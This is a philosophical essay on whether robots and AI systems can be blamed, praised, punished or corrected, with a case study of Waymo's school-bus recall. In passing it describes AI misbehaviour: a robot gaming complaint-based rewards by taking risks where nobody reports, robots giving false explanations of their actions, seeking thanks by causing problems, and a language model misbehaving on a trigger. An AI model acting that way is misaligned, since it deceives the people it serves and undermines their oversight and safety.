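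Levy's account of automatic pilot is better than Søvik's. A driver can change gear without awareness because nothing much depends on it, but he needs to be aware of a child in the road if his concern for her is to affect what he does. Levy requires that information be available to the rest of the mind, which is close to access consciousness. A robot could in principle meet this requirement without feeling anything, if what it detected about the child were available to all its goals and plans. It would not meet the requirement if a separate module swerved around obstacles without passing on to the robot's planner what they were.

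List's conditions for responsibility, as Gogoshin summarises them, do not mention experience either. An entity must be able to judge what it ought to do and respond correctly to those judgements, get the information it needs to make them, and control which option it takes. A company might meet the first condition by having an ethics committee whose decisions its managers follow. List thinks it is an empirical question which artificial systems meet the conditions, and sees no reason to exclude them all in advance. He does think phenomenal consciousness matters for whether an entity has moral significance in its own right and so deserves the protections that people have.

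It helps to separate these two questions, because a thing might owe people something even if they owe it nothing. But Himma and Véliz would object to List's first condition, since they doubt that anything without experience can make a moral judgement. The case of the ethics committee does not settle the matter, because its members are conscious. We can use List's conditions to decide what to look for in a robot, but they leave open whether a robot that seemed to meet them would really be making moral judgements.

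### A ruthless taxi

Strawson emphasised that people resent ill will, so a robot incapable of ill will would seem a poor target for blame. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that a robot can show ill will without feeling anything. They compare two taxi drivers. Travis, who cares only about profit, comes across a man lying in a narrow lane late one night. Travis can't drive round him, stopping or turning back would take time, and nobody is watching, so Travis runs him over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal and the same information, does the same thing. They suggest that if Travis is ruthless, Tesber is too.

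Blameworthiness here has a limited sense, which philosophers call attributability. An agent is blameworthy in this sense if its conduct makes it fitting to attribute a bad quality, such as cruelty, to the agent and to disapprove. This does not imply that the agent deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation. This kind of blame also does not involve resentment or indignation.

Altehenger and colleagues rely on a theory by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, in which goodwill means wanting the right things for their own sake. On this theory, someone is blameworthy if he acts badly because he lacks such a desire, such as the desire not to kill people. To apply the theory to Tesber, Altehenger and colleagues have to show that it can have desires, that it lacks the desire not to kill, and that this lack explains what it did.

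They discuss four theories of what a desire is. On the first, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. On the second, it is to be in a state whose function is to produce such actions, and that function may come from learning or design as well as evolution. A third theory identifies desires with how a learning system is set up. If Louis is learning to dance and a smile from his partner Ella strengthens whatever step he has just taken, he wants people to smile at him. The delivery robot wants quick deliveries in this sense, because they raise its reward. Tesber could have desires on all three theories.

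According to the remaining theory, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure at the thought that it has happened. Altehenger and colleagues reply that this theory does not definitely rule out desires in machines, because nobody yet knows which physical systems have feelings. But we are assuming that the robot has no feelings, so on this theory it would want nothing.

Semler also replies that pleasure comes from getting what one wants, so it cannot be the same thing as wanting it. This is a good objection to equating desire with pleasure, but a weaker one to the idea that desire is a *disposition* to feel pleasure, because a disposition can differ from what it produces. The better reason to doubt the theory is that people want many things, such as a pen to write with, without any noticeable feeling.

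Altehenger and colleagues suggest that a missing cause explains something only if it could easily have been present and would have made a difference. Lack of rain can explain why crops failed, but the fact that aliens did not arrive and make every living thing immortal cannot, even though that would also have saved the crops. By this test, Tesber's lack of a desire not to kill people explains the killing, because its engineers could easily have given it that desire, and it would then have stopped. A dog or a toddler could not easily have had such a sophisticated desire, so they are not blameworthy under the theory when they hurt someone.

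This solution has a strange result for a taxi that works exactly like Tesber but whose hardware has no room for a further goal. This taxi runs over a man for the same reason, but it would apparently not be blameworthy, because its engineers could not easily have given it the missing desire. How easily someone else could have altered a taxi seems much more relevant to whether we should blame the engineers than to whether the taxi is ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues also argue that calling dogs and toddlers blameworthy would be fairly harmless, since nobody could use it to justify punishing them. But a kind of blameworthiness that applied to dogs and toddlers would be less interesting.

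They deal more successfully with Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä's objection that robots cannot be responsible because engineers gave them their goals. If a terrible childhood made Travis ruthless, it might be unfair to punish him, but he would still be ruthless. The same goes for a taxi whose goals came from an engineer.

The comparison between Travis and Tesber overlooks a difference in what they understand. Most readers will assume that Travis knows what it is to be hurt and drives on anyway, and part of what is shocking about him is that he dismisses a consideration he understands. Tesber, as described, has never taken into account that people can be hurt, so it resembles a man who has no idea that they can. Such a man would be dangerous, but "ruthless" would not quite describe him. A taxi that represented the victim's injuries in detail, compared them with the fare and preferred the fare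 would be a more convincing example of ill will, even if it felt nothing.

Their blame is also close to what Smart called dispraise, a low grade that does not imply responsibility, but theirs is a moral grade, which expresses disapproval of the agent. People can give robots such grades. Resentment involves more than grading, because a person who resents an injury usually wants whoever did it to see it from her side.

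### Judging by conduct

Gogoshin (2021) begins with Strawson's idea that responsible agents are fitting targets of people's actual practices of praise and blame, and asks what people can detect when they praise or blame someone. People cannot observe one another's motives. They ask wrongdoers to explain themselves but rarely ask people why they behaved well, and the explanations they get are often rationalisations. A man who helps a stranger in order to impress onlookers will probably get the same thanks as one who helps out of kindness.

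She also thinks the practices train only behaviour, because they work through the sting of disapproval and the pleasure of approval. She concludes that a morally responsible agent is one that can reliably act in line with moral norms, whatever goes on inside it. A robot that could do this would be responsible and belong to what philosophers call the moral community.

Gogoshin places moral autonomy (acting for moral reasons) at the top of a scale and responsibility somewhere below it, so she does not claim that morality is only good behaviour. She doesn't expect robots to have this autonomy, and she accepts that they could not feel guilty.

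The argument is weakest where it moves from what people can observe to what responsibility is. Teachers can mark only what pupils write in a French exam, but a pupil can copy every answer without knowing French. Jurors have only outward evidence of whether a killing was deliberate, yet they are trying to find out what the accused intended, and they can get it wrong. A woman who learns that her attentive nephew was after her money all along will probably take back some of her gratitude, although he did everything she thanked him for. As Gogoshin says, people are often bad at detecting motives, but motives are still among the things they are trying to detect when they hold someone responsible.

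She grants that people care about motives, and says only that their practices don't let them tell motives apart well enough. This is fair for a single act, but over time people learn a good deal about why someone behaves as he does by seeing how he acts when circumstances change. In a related objection to functionalists, Søvik argues that how people should treat a machine depends on what is true of it, and that if they are unsure what that is, they have a reason to find out.

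People can find out more about some machines than they could about a person. The delivery robot's engineers know that it loses 3 points for each complaint and none for crushed flowers, so they know why it keeps to the path when the owner is at home. It would be odd to ignore this knowledge just because nobody can look inside a human being in the same way. Large trained models are much harder to interpret, so Gogoshin's point about the limits of observation is stronger for them.

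She holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to follow them reliably, and so are not responsible. Her definition therefore also has the uncomfortable implication that a man who swindles his customers every day for thirty years is less responsible than an honest shopkeeper who does it once. But regularly choosing to swindle is no evidence that he can't deal honestly, and he may do so whenever he expects an inspection.

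In Gogoshin's favour, a stricter standard might exclude many people who now count as responsible, since much decent behaviour probably comes from fear of what others would think. It need not exclude them if it requires only the ability to respond to the reasons behind rules, which the driver who slows down only for speed cameras still has. A robot built only to follow rules would lack that ability. Gogoshin says that anyone who objects to having rule-following robots in the moral community could make sentience a condition of membership. That would exclude the robots without settling whether they were responsible for what they did.

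## Which purposes of blame and praise can still be met when the target is a robot?

When a robot hurts someone, people have to decide how to respond even if they disagree about whether it is responsible. Altehenger and Menges suggest a way to decide without settling that disagreement. They ask what blame achieves among humans and whether it would still achieve enough to be worthwhile if directed at an AI system, and they conclude that it would.

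They count anything good that blame does as a valuable function of blame, which lets them draw on rival theories. If one philosopher defines blame as a protest and another defines it as a change in a relationship, blame may well do both things even though both definitions can't be right.

If blaming a robot would do good, that is a reason to blame it even if it is not blameworthy, though other reasons may outweigh this one. People usually object to blaming the blameless because it makes them suffer unfairly, and Altehenger and Menges point out that this objection does not apply if the target cannot suffer. A robot's lack of feeling, which many philosophers treat as a reason not to blame it, therefore also removes one of the main objections to blaming it. Other objections remain, such as that the accusation can be false.

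Suppose a courier cycles along a pavement to save time, knocks over a man and breaks his wrist. Suppose also that a delivery robot breaks a woman's wrist because it gives more weight to being on time than to keeping clear of people. Both victims are furious. What the man's anger can achieve depends partly on how the courier can respond, and the robot can respond in only some of the same ways.

### Making the wrongdoer suffer

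Retributivists think that guilty people deserve to suffer, so they value blame partly because it hurts. Blame can hurt the courier, who may feel ashamed or lose sleep. Altehenger and Menges doubt that it could harm a robot. They suggest that to harm something, one must at least cause it pain, frustrate its desires, set back its interests or make its life worse. They think present robots feel no pain, and they find it unclear what a robot's interests or quality of life would be. A robot may have desires, but blame would not normally frustrate them, since the woman's anger does not make the robot's deliveries late.

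Engineers could build a robot whose goals are frustrated by blame, like the one that lost reward for each complaint, but few retributivists would be satisfied with merely lowering its reward.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar point about weapons in a 2007 paper, "Killer Robots", which The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, but Sparrow cannot find anyone to try for the aircraft's attack. The programmers may have taken reasonable care and warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets. The commander's orders did not determine what it would do. The army could destroy the aircraft, which might frustrate its desires, but Sparrow denies that this would be punishment,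 because the aircraft would not suffer.

Sparrow also requires the suffering to be such that people who inflicted it on the innocent would feel they had done serious wrong. If engineers built an aircraft that could suffer like that, there would be little point in sending it to war in place of a soldier, because its suffering would matter too. He thinks it unjust to use autonomous weapons, because an army owes it even to its enemies that "someone should accept responsibility for their deaths".

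The essay in The Gradient argues that most good reasons for punishing people do not require the offender to suffer. Punishment can deter others, restore trust, condemn the act and teach the offender. People may have to suffer to learn, because the guilt that helps them correct their mistakes is painful. A robot could instead have what the essay calls "machine guilt", a painless internal state that represents how wrong an act was and makes the robot revise its later choices. The essay concedes that treatment which harms nobody may not strictly be punishment, but argues that there is no reason to care about this. If people want the robot to suffer because they would enjoy it, that is a reason to object to the desire.

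This is a good reply from a forward-looking point of view, but it also makes punishing robots look unnecessary. As the essay acknowledges, engineers could have a robot revise its choices as soon as someone tells it that it did wrong. It is also doubtful that the dead soldiers' families would feel respected if the army scrapped an aircraft, because the army would lose some money but nobody in it would have accepted responsibility.

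Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller deny that there must always be someone to blame. If engineers rightly design a bridge for the worst rain in 500 years and it collapses in heavier rain, it may be that nobody did anything wrong. They think an army may use autonomous weapons that endanger non-combatants less than human troops would, provided the risk is as low as technology allows. The essay objects that a soldier who commits a war crime is to blame however well the army trained him. That objection assumes the weapon is an aircraft that makes choices much as a soldier does, but Simpson and Müller have simpler weapons in mind.

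John Danaher (2016) thinks people have an innate desire to see wrongdoers get what they deserve. If a robot kills someone, people may find no guilty human and may not think the robot deserves punishment either, so nothing will satisfy that desire. Danaher calls this the retribution gap. He fears that people will look for a scapegoat, such as a programmer who did nothing wrong. Gogoshin reports that he also fears they will lose trust in the law.

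Danaher suggests some answers himself. The law could make commanders liable for whatever their robots do, or people might come to see robots as human enough to punish. He also thinks the gap could be an opportunity, because it might lead people to take other justifications of punishment more seriously. Gogoshin mentions two further replies. Kraaijeveld tries to show that people's retributive intuitions are unreliable, but that would hardly help an official facing an angry crowd. Peter Königs more usefully points out that penalties meant to prevent future harm can also satisfy the public. If a court makes the delivery company pay the woman and keep its robots off pavements, many people will feel that the company got what it deserved, even if the judge only meant to protect other pedestrians.

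Altehenger and Menges don't think making guilty people suffer is good in itself, so they don't mind if blaming a robot doesn't make it suffer. A retributivist would mind, but could still accept the rest of their argument.

### Changing what the target does

The courier may ride more slowly after the man shouts at him. But he may also resolve to slow down and then fail to do it when he is late, or insist that the man should have looked where he was going. Altehenger and Menges think a robot could be easier to influence, because it has no weakness of will to keep it from acting on what it has learned, and good programmers can prevent it from responding to blame by blaming others.

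The comparison with weakness of will is too favourable to robots, because the language model that misbehaved when someone mentioned a fishing trip had no temptation to resist. But its good behaviour still depended on the circumstances, like that of a man who keeps his resolutions only when sober.

Altehenger and Menges describe two ways in which blame could change a robot. The robot might learn from the blame on its own, or it might alert a human supervisor, who would decide whether the complaints were fair and reprogram it. In the second case, blame works much like complaints about a toaster. If enough customers write angry letters about toasters that catch fire, the manufacturer may redesign them, but this hardly shows that it makes sense to blame a toaster.

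A good reason to design robots to understand blame is that people who have just been injured tend to express anger rather than calmly report what happened. This is a better reason than the idea that anger teaches more, since even a robot that learns by itself might learn as much from a calm report. The essay in The Gradient argues that human behaviour is too unpredictable for a robot that follows fixed rules, and gives the example of self-service checkouts, which still need staff nearby to handle unusual cases. People use criticism partly to help one another deal with unfamiliar situations, so a robot that couldn't interpret it would miss much of the information it needed.

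### Being understood

A person who blames someone often wants more than a change in behaviour. In a passage that Gogoshin quotes, the philosopher Coleen Macnamara describes blame as a message meant to elicit a response amounting to "uptake of the message sent". Miranda Fricker thinks the intended response is remorse, which she calls "a pained moral perception of the wrong one has done". If blame succeeds, the wrongdoer comes to see what he did as the victim sees it.

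The courier can recognise why the man is angry, feel guilty, apologise, and do the man's shopping until his wrist heals. The man may then forgive him.

In 2024, Altehenger and Menges thought it implausible that anyone could have such a conversation with existing AI systems. They said that even the designers often could not tell why a system had reached one conclusion and not another, and that ChatGPT could not explain or justify its decisions either. Chatbots now readily offer reasons and apologies when someone complains, but the reasons may not be the real ones. Champagne's *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility* quotes roboticists who found that the parts of a robot whose explanations people trust most are not always the parts that contribute most to its performance. A robot could therefore tell the woman that it had not seen her when it had detected her and kept going.

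Some of what Macnamara calls uptake does not require feelings. A robot could work out which act the woman was complaining about and how serious it was, change its priorities, and tell her about the change. Christian List has proposed backing AI systems with assets or insurance so that they or their legal representatives can pay for the harm the systems cause. The woman might then get an explanation, a safer robot and some money. The essay in The Gradient argues that a robot that acknowledged its fault and revised its choices would deserve blame, as far as the communicative purpose of blame is concerned.

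The woman would not get remorse, though. The courier's guilt is unpleasant for him, so if the man can see it, the man has some evidence that the apology is sincere. The guilt also gives the man a reason to forgive him.

Babushkina argues in *Robots to Blame?* that blaming robots does not satisfy the rational constraints on blame or on related attitudes and practices, such as resentment, forgiveness and punishment. Forgiveness shows why this is plausible. When the man forgives the courier, he gives up a justified resentment, usually because the courier now condemns the act too. If the company updates the robot, the woman has good reason to stop fearing it, but this is not forgiveness, just as a cyclist who trusts her bicycle again after mending the brakes has not forgiven it. The woman may stop resenting the robot, but it can do nothing to earn that, which gives her a reason not to hold on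 to her resentment.

Babushkina also argues that blaming robots is morally wrong in itself. That claim is harder to accept if blame cannot hurt robots. She wants to preserve justifiable moral practices as robots take over roles that only people used to have. But if the danger is to those practices, it depends on the empirical question of whether shouting at robots makes people worse at blaming one another.

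Altehenger and Menges also reply to the doubt that robots can take part in a moral conversation. Like Vargas, they point out that blaming the dead can benefit the living, citing American slaveholders and German Nazis as examples. People could similarly discuss a self-driving car that puts getting its passengers home quickly above pedestrians' safety.

They could, and it might do them good. But a town can also argue about a dangerous road junction, and learn a lot about what drivers owe pedestrians, without blaming the junction. The slaveholders are an imperfect parallel too, because they could have understood the complaint while they were alive, which is partly why people condemn them.

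### Responsible in some ways but not others

A robot that can explain itself but not feel guilty might be responsible in one way and not in another. *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) draws on David Shoemaker's theory of three kinds of responsibility. One is attributability, the sense in which the taxi Tesber might be blameworthy. The other two are answerability and accountability. A person is answerable for an act if others can ask her to justify it, and accountable for it if they can fittingly resent it or demand amends.

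Tigard does not think machines can have the full responsibility of human beings, but he thinks some of the ways people hold one another responsible can extend to them. For example, sanctions might guide a machine that learns from feedback. He expects sanctions to work less well on a machine more intelligent than people.

Tigard contrasts two views of responsibility. The first bases responsibility on people's practices, so someone is responsible because others hold her responsible. The second treats responsibility as a fact about her that others try to discover. He does not want to adopt either view in its extreme form.

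Champagne argues that responsibility is a fact. He imagines a tourist in China whom officials wrongly accuse of spying. State television broadcasts the story and more than a billion people blame him, but he still does not know where the missing briefcase is. Champagne also describes a woman in Quebec who worked as a nurse for 20 years before health officials discovered she was an impostor. She may have done the job well, but people still cared that she was not a real nurse. He adds that robots have no "skin in the game" because they have nothing vital to gain or lose.

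The tourist example shows that blame does not make anyone guilty, but not that responsibility is independent of human practices, because people who punish spies already accept that they should not punish someone who isn't one. The nurse example supports Champagne's view better. The president of the Quebec nurses' order was alarmed because the nurse *could have* done something with serious consequences for patients, even if she never had. What a robot would do in an unfamiliar situation also depends on what it is really like, so its owners have reason to examine it closely, but this does not show that the robot must have something to lose.

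Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, answers that few theorists hold either view in its extreme form, and that Strawson's influence shows that many philosophers start from human practices. He agrees with Champagne that AI systems are too unlike people to have the same sorts of responsibility. Altehenger and Menges do not have to take a side, since they never claim that blaming a robot would make it responsible.

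### Protest

Suppose the courier laughs and rides off. The man shouts after him anyway, to make clear to himself and everyone in the street that he does not accept such treatment. Matt Talbert thinks this kind of protest is largely for the protester and his fellow sufferers. Angela Smith adds that protesters want the wrong to be recognised, whether by the wrongdoer or by the rest of the community. Altehenger and Menges point out that people protest against dictators who will never hear about it. They think it makes just as much sense for pedestrians to protest against a self-driving car that treats their safety as less important than its passengers' time.

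But the courier does contribute to the man's protest, even as he rides away. By riding fast on the pavement, he treated a few minutes of his own time as more important than the man's safety, and the man was rejecting that judgement. The woman can likewise reject the robot's ranking of punctuality above her safety. If it had hit her because its camera had failed, there would be no ranking to reject, and shouting at it would be more like kicking a door. But somebody at the company probably chose the robot's priorities or failed to check them, and she has more reason to protest to that person, who could admit that the priorities were wrong.

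### Affirming a norm before others

People who express blame also reveal something about themselves. If someone angrily tells a colleague that his joke was racist, the victim of the joke learns that she has an ally, and everyone else in the room learns what the speaker will not tolerate. David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas think sending such signals is an important function of blame. They note that people often send them when the wrongdoer is absent, since they blame others behind their backs much more often than to their faces.

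Blame can show other people what the blamer values. If it can do this when the wrongdoer is absent, it should do it almost as well when the wrongdoer is a robot. Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that gives priority to white customers. A diner who objects can show the others that she rejects racism and is on their side. They expect such signals to become more important as robots take over more of people's jobs.

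Blame is probably a weaker signal when its target is a robot, though. Altehenger and Menges say that people can trust the signal because blame is almost automatic and so hard to fake. But Gogoshin describes Shoemaker and Vargas's theory as a "costly-signalling" account, and a signal is also more believable when sending it could harm the sender. Someone who rebukes a colleague may make an enemy. The robot waiter will not hold a grudge, so a diner who would never dare to confront a racist manager can safely shout at the robot.

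### Changing a relationship

T. M. Scanlon holds that to blame someone is to judge that he has damaged a relationship and to change one's attitudes towards him accordingly. For example, the courier's employer might stop trusting him with urgent parcels. Altehenger and Menges take another example from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, in which the butler Stevens plans the work of the staff. An employer who found his plans careless might give the job to someone else. If an AI system had replaced Stevens and neglected the plans to search the internet for bargains, the household could stop relying on it.

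Altehenger and Menges argue that people can have relationships with organizations and animals as well as with other people. Donors can lose trust in a charity, for example, as some might have done when a Greenpeace activist parachuted into a football stadium in Munich and injured two spectators. In case someone objects that charities consist of people, they add that owners also change how they treat a pet that bites.

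This purpose is the easiest to achieve with a robot, because the robot only has to meet or fall short of people's expectations. But it is also the least like what most people mean by blame, since people stop relying on washing machines too. Altehenger and Menges can reply that the household is responding to the system's priorities, which a washing machine lacks, but the household could do that without any of the indignation that the real Stevens might face.

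### If the makers escape blame

People who blame a robot may forget about the company that made it. Altehenger and Menges accept that this danger is real and may sometimes be a good enough reason to blame only the designer or the company. They also think that in some cases no human will be to blame, so blaming the robot lets no one escape blame. In other cases, they suggest, the victim may need immediate support, and condemning the robot in front of her may be the only way to give it, because the real culprit is elsewhere. Such cases must be rare, since a bystander could just as well help the victim and condemn the company.

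### Encouragement, gratitude and credit

Altehenger and Menges discuss only blame, but their method also works for praise. Suppose another courier finds the woman lying on the pavement, calls an ambulance and waits with her until it arrives. Suppose also that a delivery robot does the same for someone else on a different street.

Praise encourages people partly by telling them they did the right thing and partly by keeping up their spirits. If nobody thanks the courier, he may not bother next time. The robot won't get discouraged, so it needs only the information. Its engineers would also have to keep it from seeking thanks for their own sake. Otherwise, it might drop parcels so that people would thank it for picking them up. Gogoshin quotes a claim that certain kinds of praise can make people want to do what they were praised for, for its own sake. For a robot, the nearest equivalent would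 be training that made it give weight to people's safety whether or not anyone thanked it.

Gratitude depends more on what the helper is like. Strawson describes it as a response to goodwill, and if the taxi Tesber could show ill will without feelings, as the theory discussed earlier holds, a robot could show goodwill too. The woman could then have some reason to be grateful to a robot that stopped because it gave weight to her safety. But the courier also gave up part of his afternoon and may have had trouble with his employer, whereas a robot has no time of its own to give up. Grateful people also usually want to do something for whoever helped them, and a robot without feelings couldn't enjoy anything they did for it.

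People may have reason to thank robots anyway. Tigard mentions "Pretty Please", a feature Google added to its voice assistant in 2018 to help people be more polite. Thanking a machine may be good practice for the speaker, just as protesting against one may benefit the protester.

Credit helps people know whom they can rely on, and a robot can earn a reputation for being reliable. If one model of delivery robot consistently stops for injured people, cities have a reason to prefer it. But giving the robot a medal or a pay rise would be pointless. People also use some credit to recognise whose achievement something was. If Hakli and Mäkelä are right in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that products of engineering cannot be responsible, the moral credit for a rescue belongs to people, such as the engineers who taught the robot to recognise someone in trouble.

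Gogoshin thinks it may be more practical to credit groups than individuals when people work with AI systems. Then nobody has to decide how much the robot contributed to a result. But a group can divide credit as unfairly as an individual can, and an engineer who did most of the work may be no happier to share the credit with 50 colleagues than with a machine.

### What would be lost

A robot cannot suffer or feel remorse, so some purposes of blame will be harder to achieve as robots take over more human work. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin argues that nothing of real value is at risk. She thinks people can get what they really want from blame without blaming. She disagrees with Altehenger and Menges about how to respond, since she assumes AI systems are not responsible and thinks blaming them would have no useful effect on them.

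Gogoshin reduces the purposes of blame to two main ones. Blame makes people behave more responsibly, which prevents harm, and it gets wrongdoers to repair the harm they have done. Both help people trust one another and cooperate. She thinks engineers can make robots trustworthy enough by other means. They can measure how often a robot makes mistakes, restrict what it does and where, and keep it out of use until the risk is acceptable. She adds that robots lack some of the selfish impulses and righteous anger that lead people to do terrible things.

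Gogoshin thinks people overestimate how much repair they get from human wrongdoers. An apology may not undo much of the harm, and nobody can demand genuine remorse. Many people in prison come from such poor and troubled backgrounds that they have little chance of making amends, and others then also blame them for that failure. Robots are easy to reform, and people can repair much of the damage robots do. A victim may still want to see that someone has not got away with it. Gogoshin thinks people should resist this desire if it is for retribution, and that they can satisfy it in other ways if it is a desire to uphold a norm.

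*Who is responsible? (2025)* takes a similar view, arguing that robots make existing faults in practices of blame and praise more obvious, rather than threatening practices that work well. It also warns that robots may get people "stuck in the past" by carrying old faults in how people blame one another into how they deal with machines.

Gogoshin is persuasive about preventing harm, which seldom requires anyone to be angry with a robot, but she is less persuasive about remorse. Remorse can be valuable even though people often don't get it, and the elderly man would be right to prefer a sincere apology from the courier to a form letter. Still, the woman has not lost much by getting no remorse from the delivery robot, because she had no relationship with it to restore. A patient might lose more if a robot replaced a nurse she had known for years and then treated her carelessly.

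Gogoshin proposes that everyone with a legitimate stake in an AI system should have a say before anyone uses it. They should know what it does and how often it fails, and agree that it is necessary and serves the public interest. She accepts that this would require drastic changes. She also discusses Maximilian Kiener's suggestion that people involved in developing or using an AI system could take on a duty to answer for it, which might include apologising to those it harms and checking how they are. The woman with the broken wrist could then direct her anger at someone able to understand it.

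## Who or what should be corrected when a robot does wrong, and how?

The woman whose wrist the delivery robot broke may get an apology from the company, but she will also want someone to stop the robot from hurting other people. Floridi and Sanders, who call artificial agents accountable but not responsible, set out three ways to do this in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). People can monitor and modify the agent, disconnect it from its network, or delete it without keeping a backup. They wrote with software in mind, but people can do much the same to a robot on wheels. With the measures that engineers and regulators now use, the list becomes a rough ladder:

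- monitoring, which means watching what the robot does;
- modification, through new code or retraining;
- restricted use, which limits where, when or how fast the robot may travel;
- recall, in which a manufacturer has to repair every robot with the same defect;
- disconnection, which takes the robot out of service;
- deletion, which removes its software for good.

When engineers don't yet understand a dangerous fault, they should usually restrict the robot or take it out of service first and modify it later, even if modifying it is the milder measure. They can't retrain the delivery robot properly until they know why it hit the woman, and finding out may take weeks, but they can keep it off pavements the same afternoon.

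If one of a company's 500 delivery robots hits someone and they all run the same software, that robot is probably no more dangerous than the other 499, whereas a human courier's accident is little reason to suspect the other couriers. Scrapping the one robot would leave the same fault in the rest, so the company has to correct the shared software, unless the cause was peculiar to that robot, such as a dirty camera.

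### Incentives for the robot and for everyone else

A robot's reward signal influences what the robot does, while a fine influences what the company does and affects the robot only if someone changes its software as a result. Suppose a city charges the company $1,000 every time one of its robots knocks someone over. The engineers might respond by making the robots lose reward for collisions. But if they carelessly penalize only the collisions that people report, the robots could learn to take more risks on streets where nobody complains, even though the city gave the company a sensible incentive.

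Owners and users have incentives too. If a restaurant pays extra for meals that arrive within 20 minutes and can choose a "fast" setting, fining the manufacturer may not slow the robots down. In Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out that one company might develop a driving system, a second might put it in a vehicle and a third might buy the vehicles. A regulator would then have to work out which of them could fix a fault. Robotaxis are simpler for now, because Waymo, by far the largest operator in the United States, controls the software and owns the cars.

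### A robotaxi and a school bus

An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign when children are getting on or off. Drivers who have to stop must wait until the signals end. Suppose a woman in Austin, Texas, stops for a bus, gets impatient and drives past it before the signals end. A driverless taxi then also stops and drives past too early.

The woman may have to pay a fine. In Texas in 2019, this was $500 to $1,250, or $1,000 to $2,000 for a second conviction within five years, according to *H.B. No. 4070*, a bill by Oliverson, Thierry and Murr in the state legislature. The state can also suspend a repeat offender's licence for up to six months, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine. Elsewhere she might get points on her licence and lose it if she collected too many.

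Parents at the bus stop may also shout at her. If this makes her realise that a child could have run out in front of her, it may do more good than the fine. But other drivers will learn little from it, and there are many of them. School Bus Fleet reports that Texas bus drivers in a survey counted 9,825 violations in one day.

Waymo's taxis have also passed stopped school buses, and the company had to explain why to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo designs its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, it released software that predicted other road users' behavior in a new way. Cars running this software sometimes stopped for a school bus, incorrectly determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the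 bus's lights were still flashing.

The car moved because its software put keeping out of the way ahead of waiting for the bus. Both rules were sensible, but the software ranked them wrongly, so it would be odd to reproach the car for impatience. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and corrected the ranking in a software update. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed the update in all 3,067 affected vehicles.

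Fining one woman cannot change how 3,067 drivers behave in under two weeks. A Waymo spokesperson told CNN that human drivers learn only from their own experiences, whereas the company applies what it learns to its whole fleet. That is an advantage, although people do learn from seeing others get fined. But a company can also spread a mistake to its whole fleet, as Waymo did with the August release, while human drivers don't all pick up the same bad habit in the same month.

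The recall itself repaired nothing, because Waymo had finished updating the cars more than three weeks before it filed the report on 10 December. No car had to go back to a garage. The report recorded what the defect was, when the company learned of it and what it had done. Regulators could later check whether the update had worked.

### Whether the correction worked

NHTSA had begun investigating in October 2025, after a media report that a Waymo car had failed to remain stopped for a school bus (Michigan Public, 2025). The Austin school district then wrote to the company about 19 violations. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. According to The Robot Report, the district said that five of the violations happened after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem.

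The district asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, Topka emailed Waymo on NHTSA's behalf to ask whether it had complied or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused the district's request because it believed its recent updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

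The district had the better argument. Staying off the roads for a few hours a day would have protected the children even if the engineers had misunderstood the fault, and Waymo could have returned once it had evidence that the update worked. The restriction would have inconvenienced passengers, and some might have travelled with less careful human drivers instead, but the harm would have been modest because it would have lasted only a few weeks.

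An incident in Austin shows why engineers may need to correct more than one thing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. It asked a human assistant in Novi, Michigan, whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

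The previous November's update was not enough to prevent this, because a human assistant had given the car a wrong answer. Waymo could give its assistants better training or a clearer view of the road. It could also program its cars to keep waiting when their sensors detect flashing lights, whatever the assistant tells them. Unlike the car, the assistant could feel terrible about the mistake and resolve to look more carefully, but that would not help if the picture on the screen was unclear.

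Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Three passed before the Waymo had sent its question, and one followed the Waymo past it. No software update could have corrected all five drivers, but the bus had cameras for recording vehicles that fail to stop, so the authorities could at least try to find the drivers and fine them. Nagin thinks this kind of certainty of being caught deters people.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had solved the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but citations depend on someone noticing a violation and reporting it. NHTSA still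 has to find out what caused the later incidents.

### Notices instead of tickets

The Texas fines would hardly trouble a large company. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the August fault, which would have totalled $15,000 even at the maximum fine for a first offence. Popular Science reports that Waymo received at least 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, totalling $65,065, or about $110 each. The parents in Haifa seem to have treated a small fine as the price of being late, and a company that tracks its spending could easily treat parking fines as the price of parking.

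Moving violations have been harder to punish because police normally ticket the driver. In 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because, as their department explained on Facebook, their citation books had no box for a robot.

California has since created a substitute. Since 1 July 2026, the rules in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) have allowed an officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law to send a notice to its manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the department, which issues permits for these cars, within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer indicates that the car put people in danger. If it doesn't, the department can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

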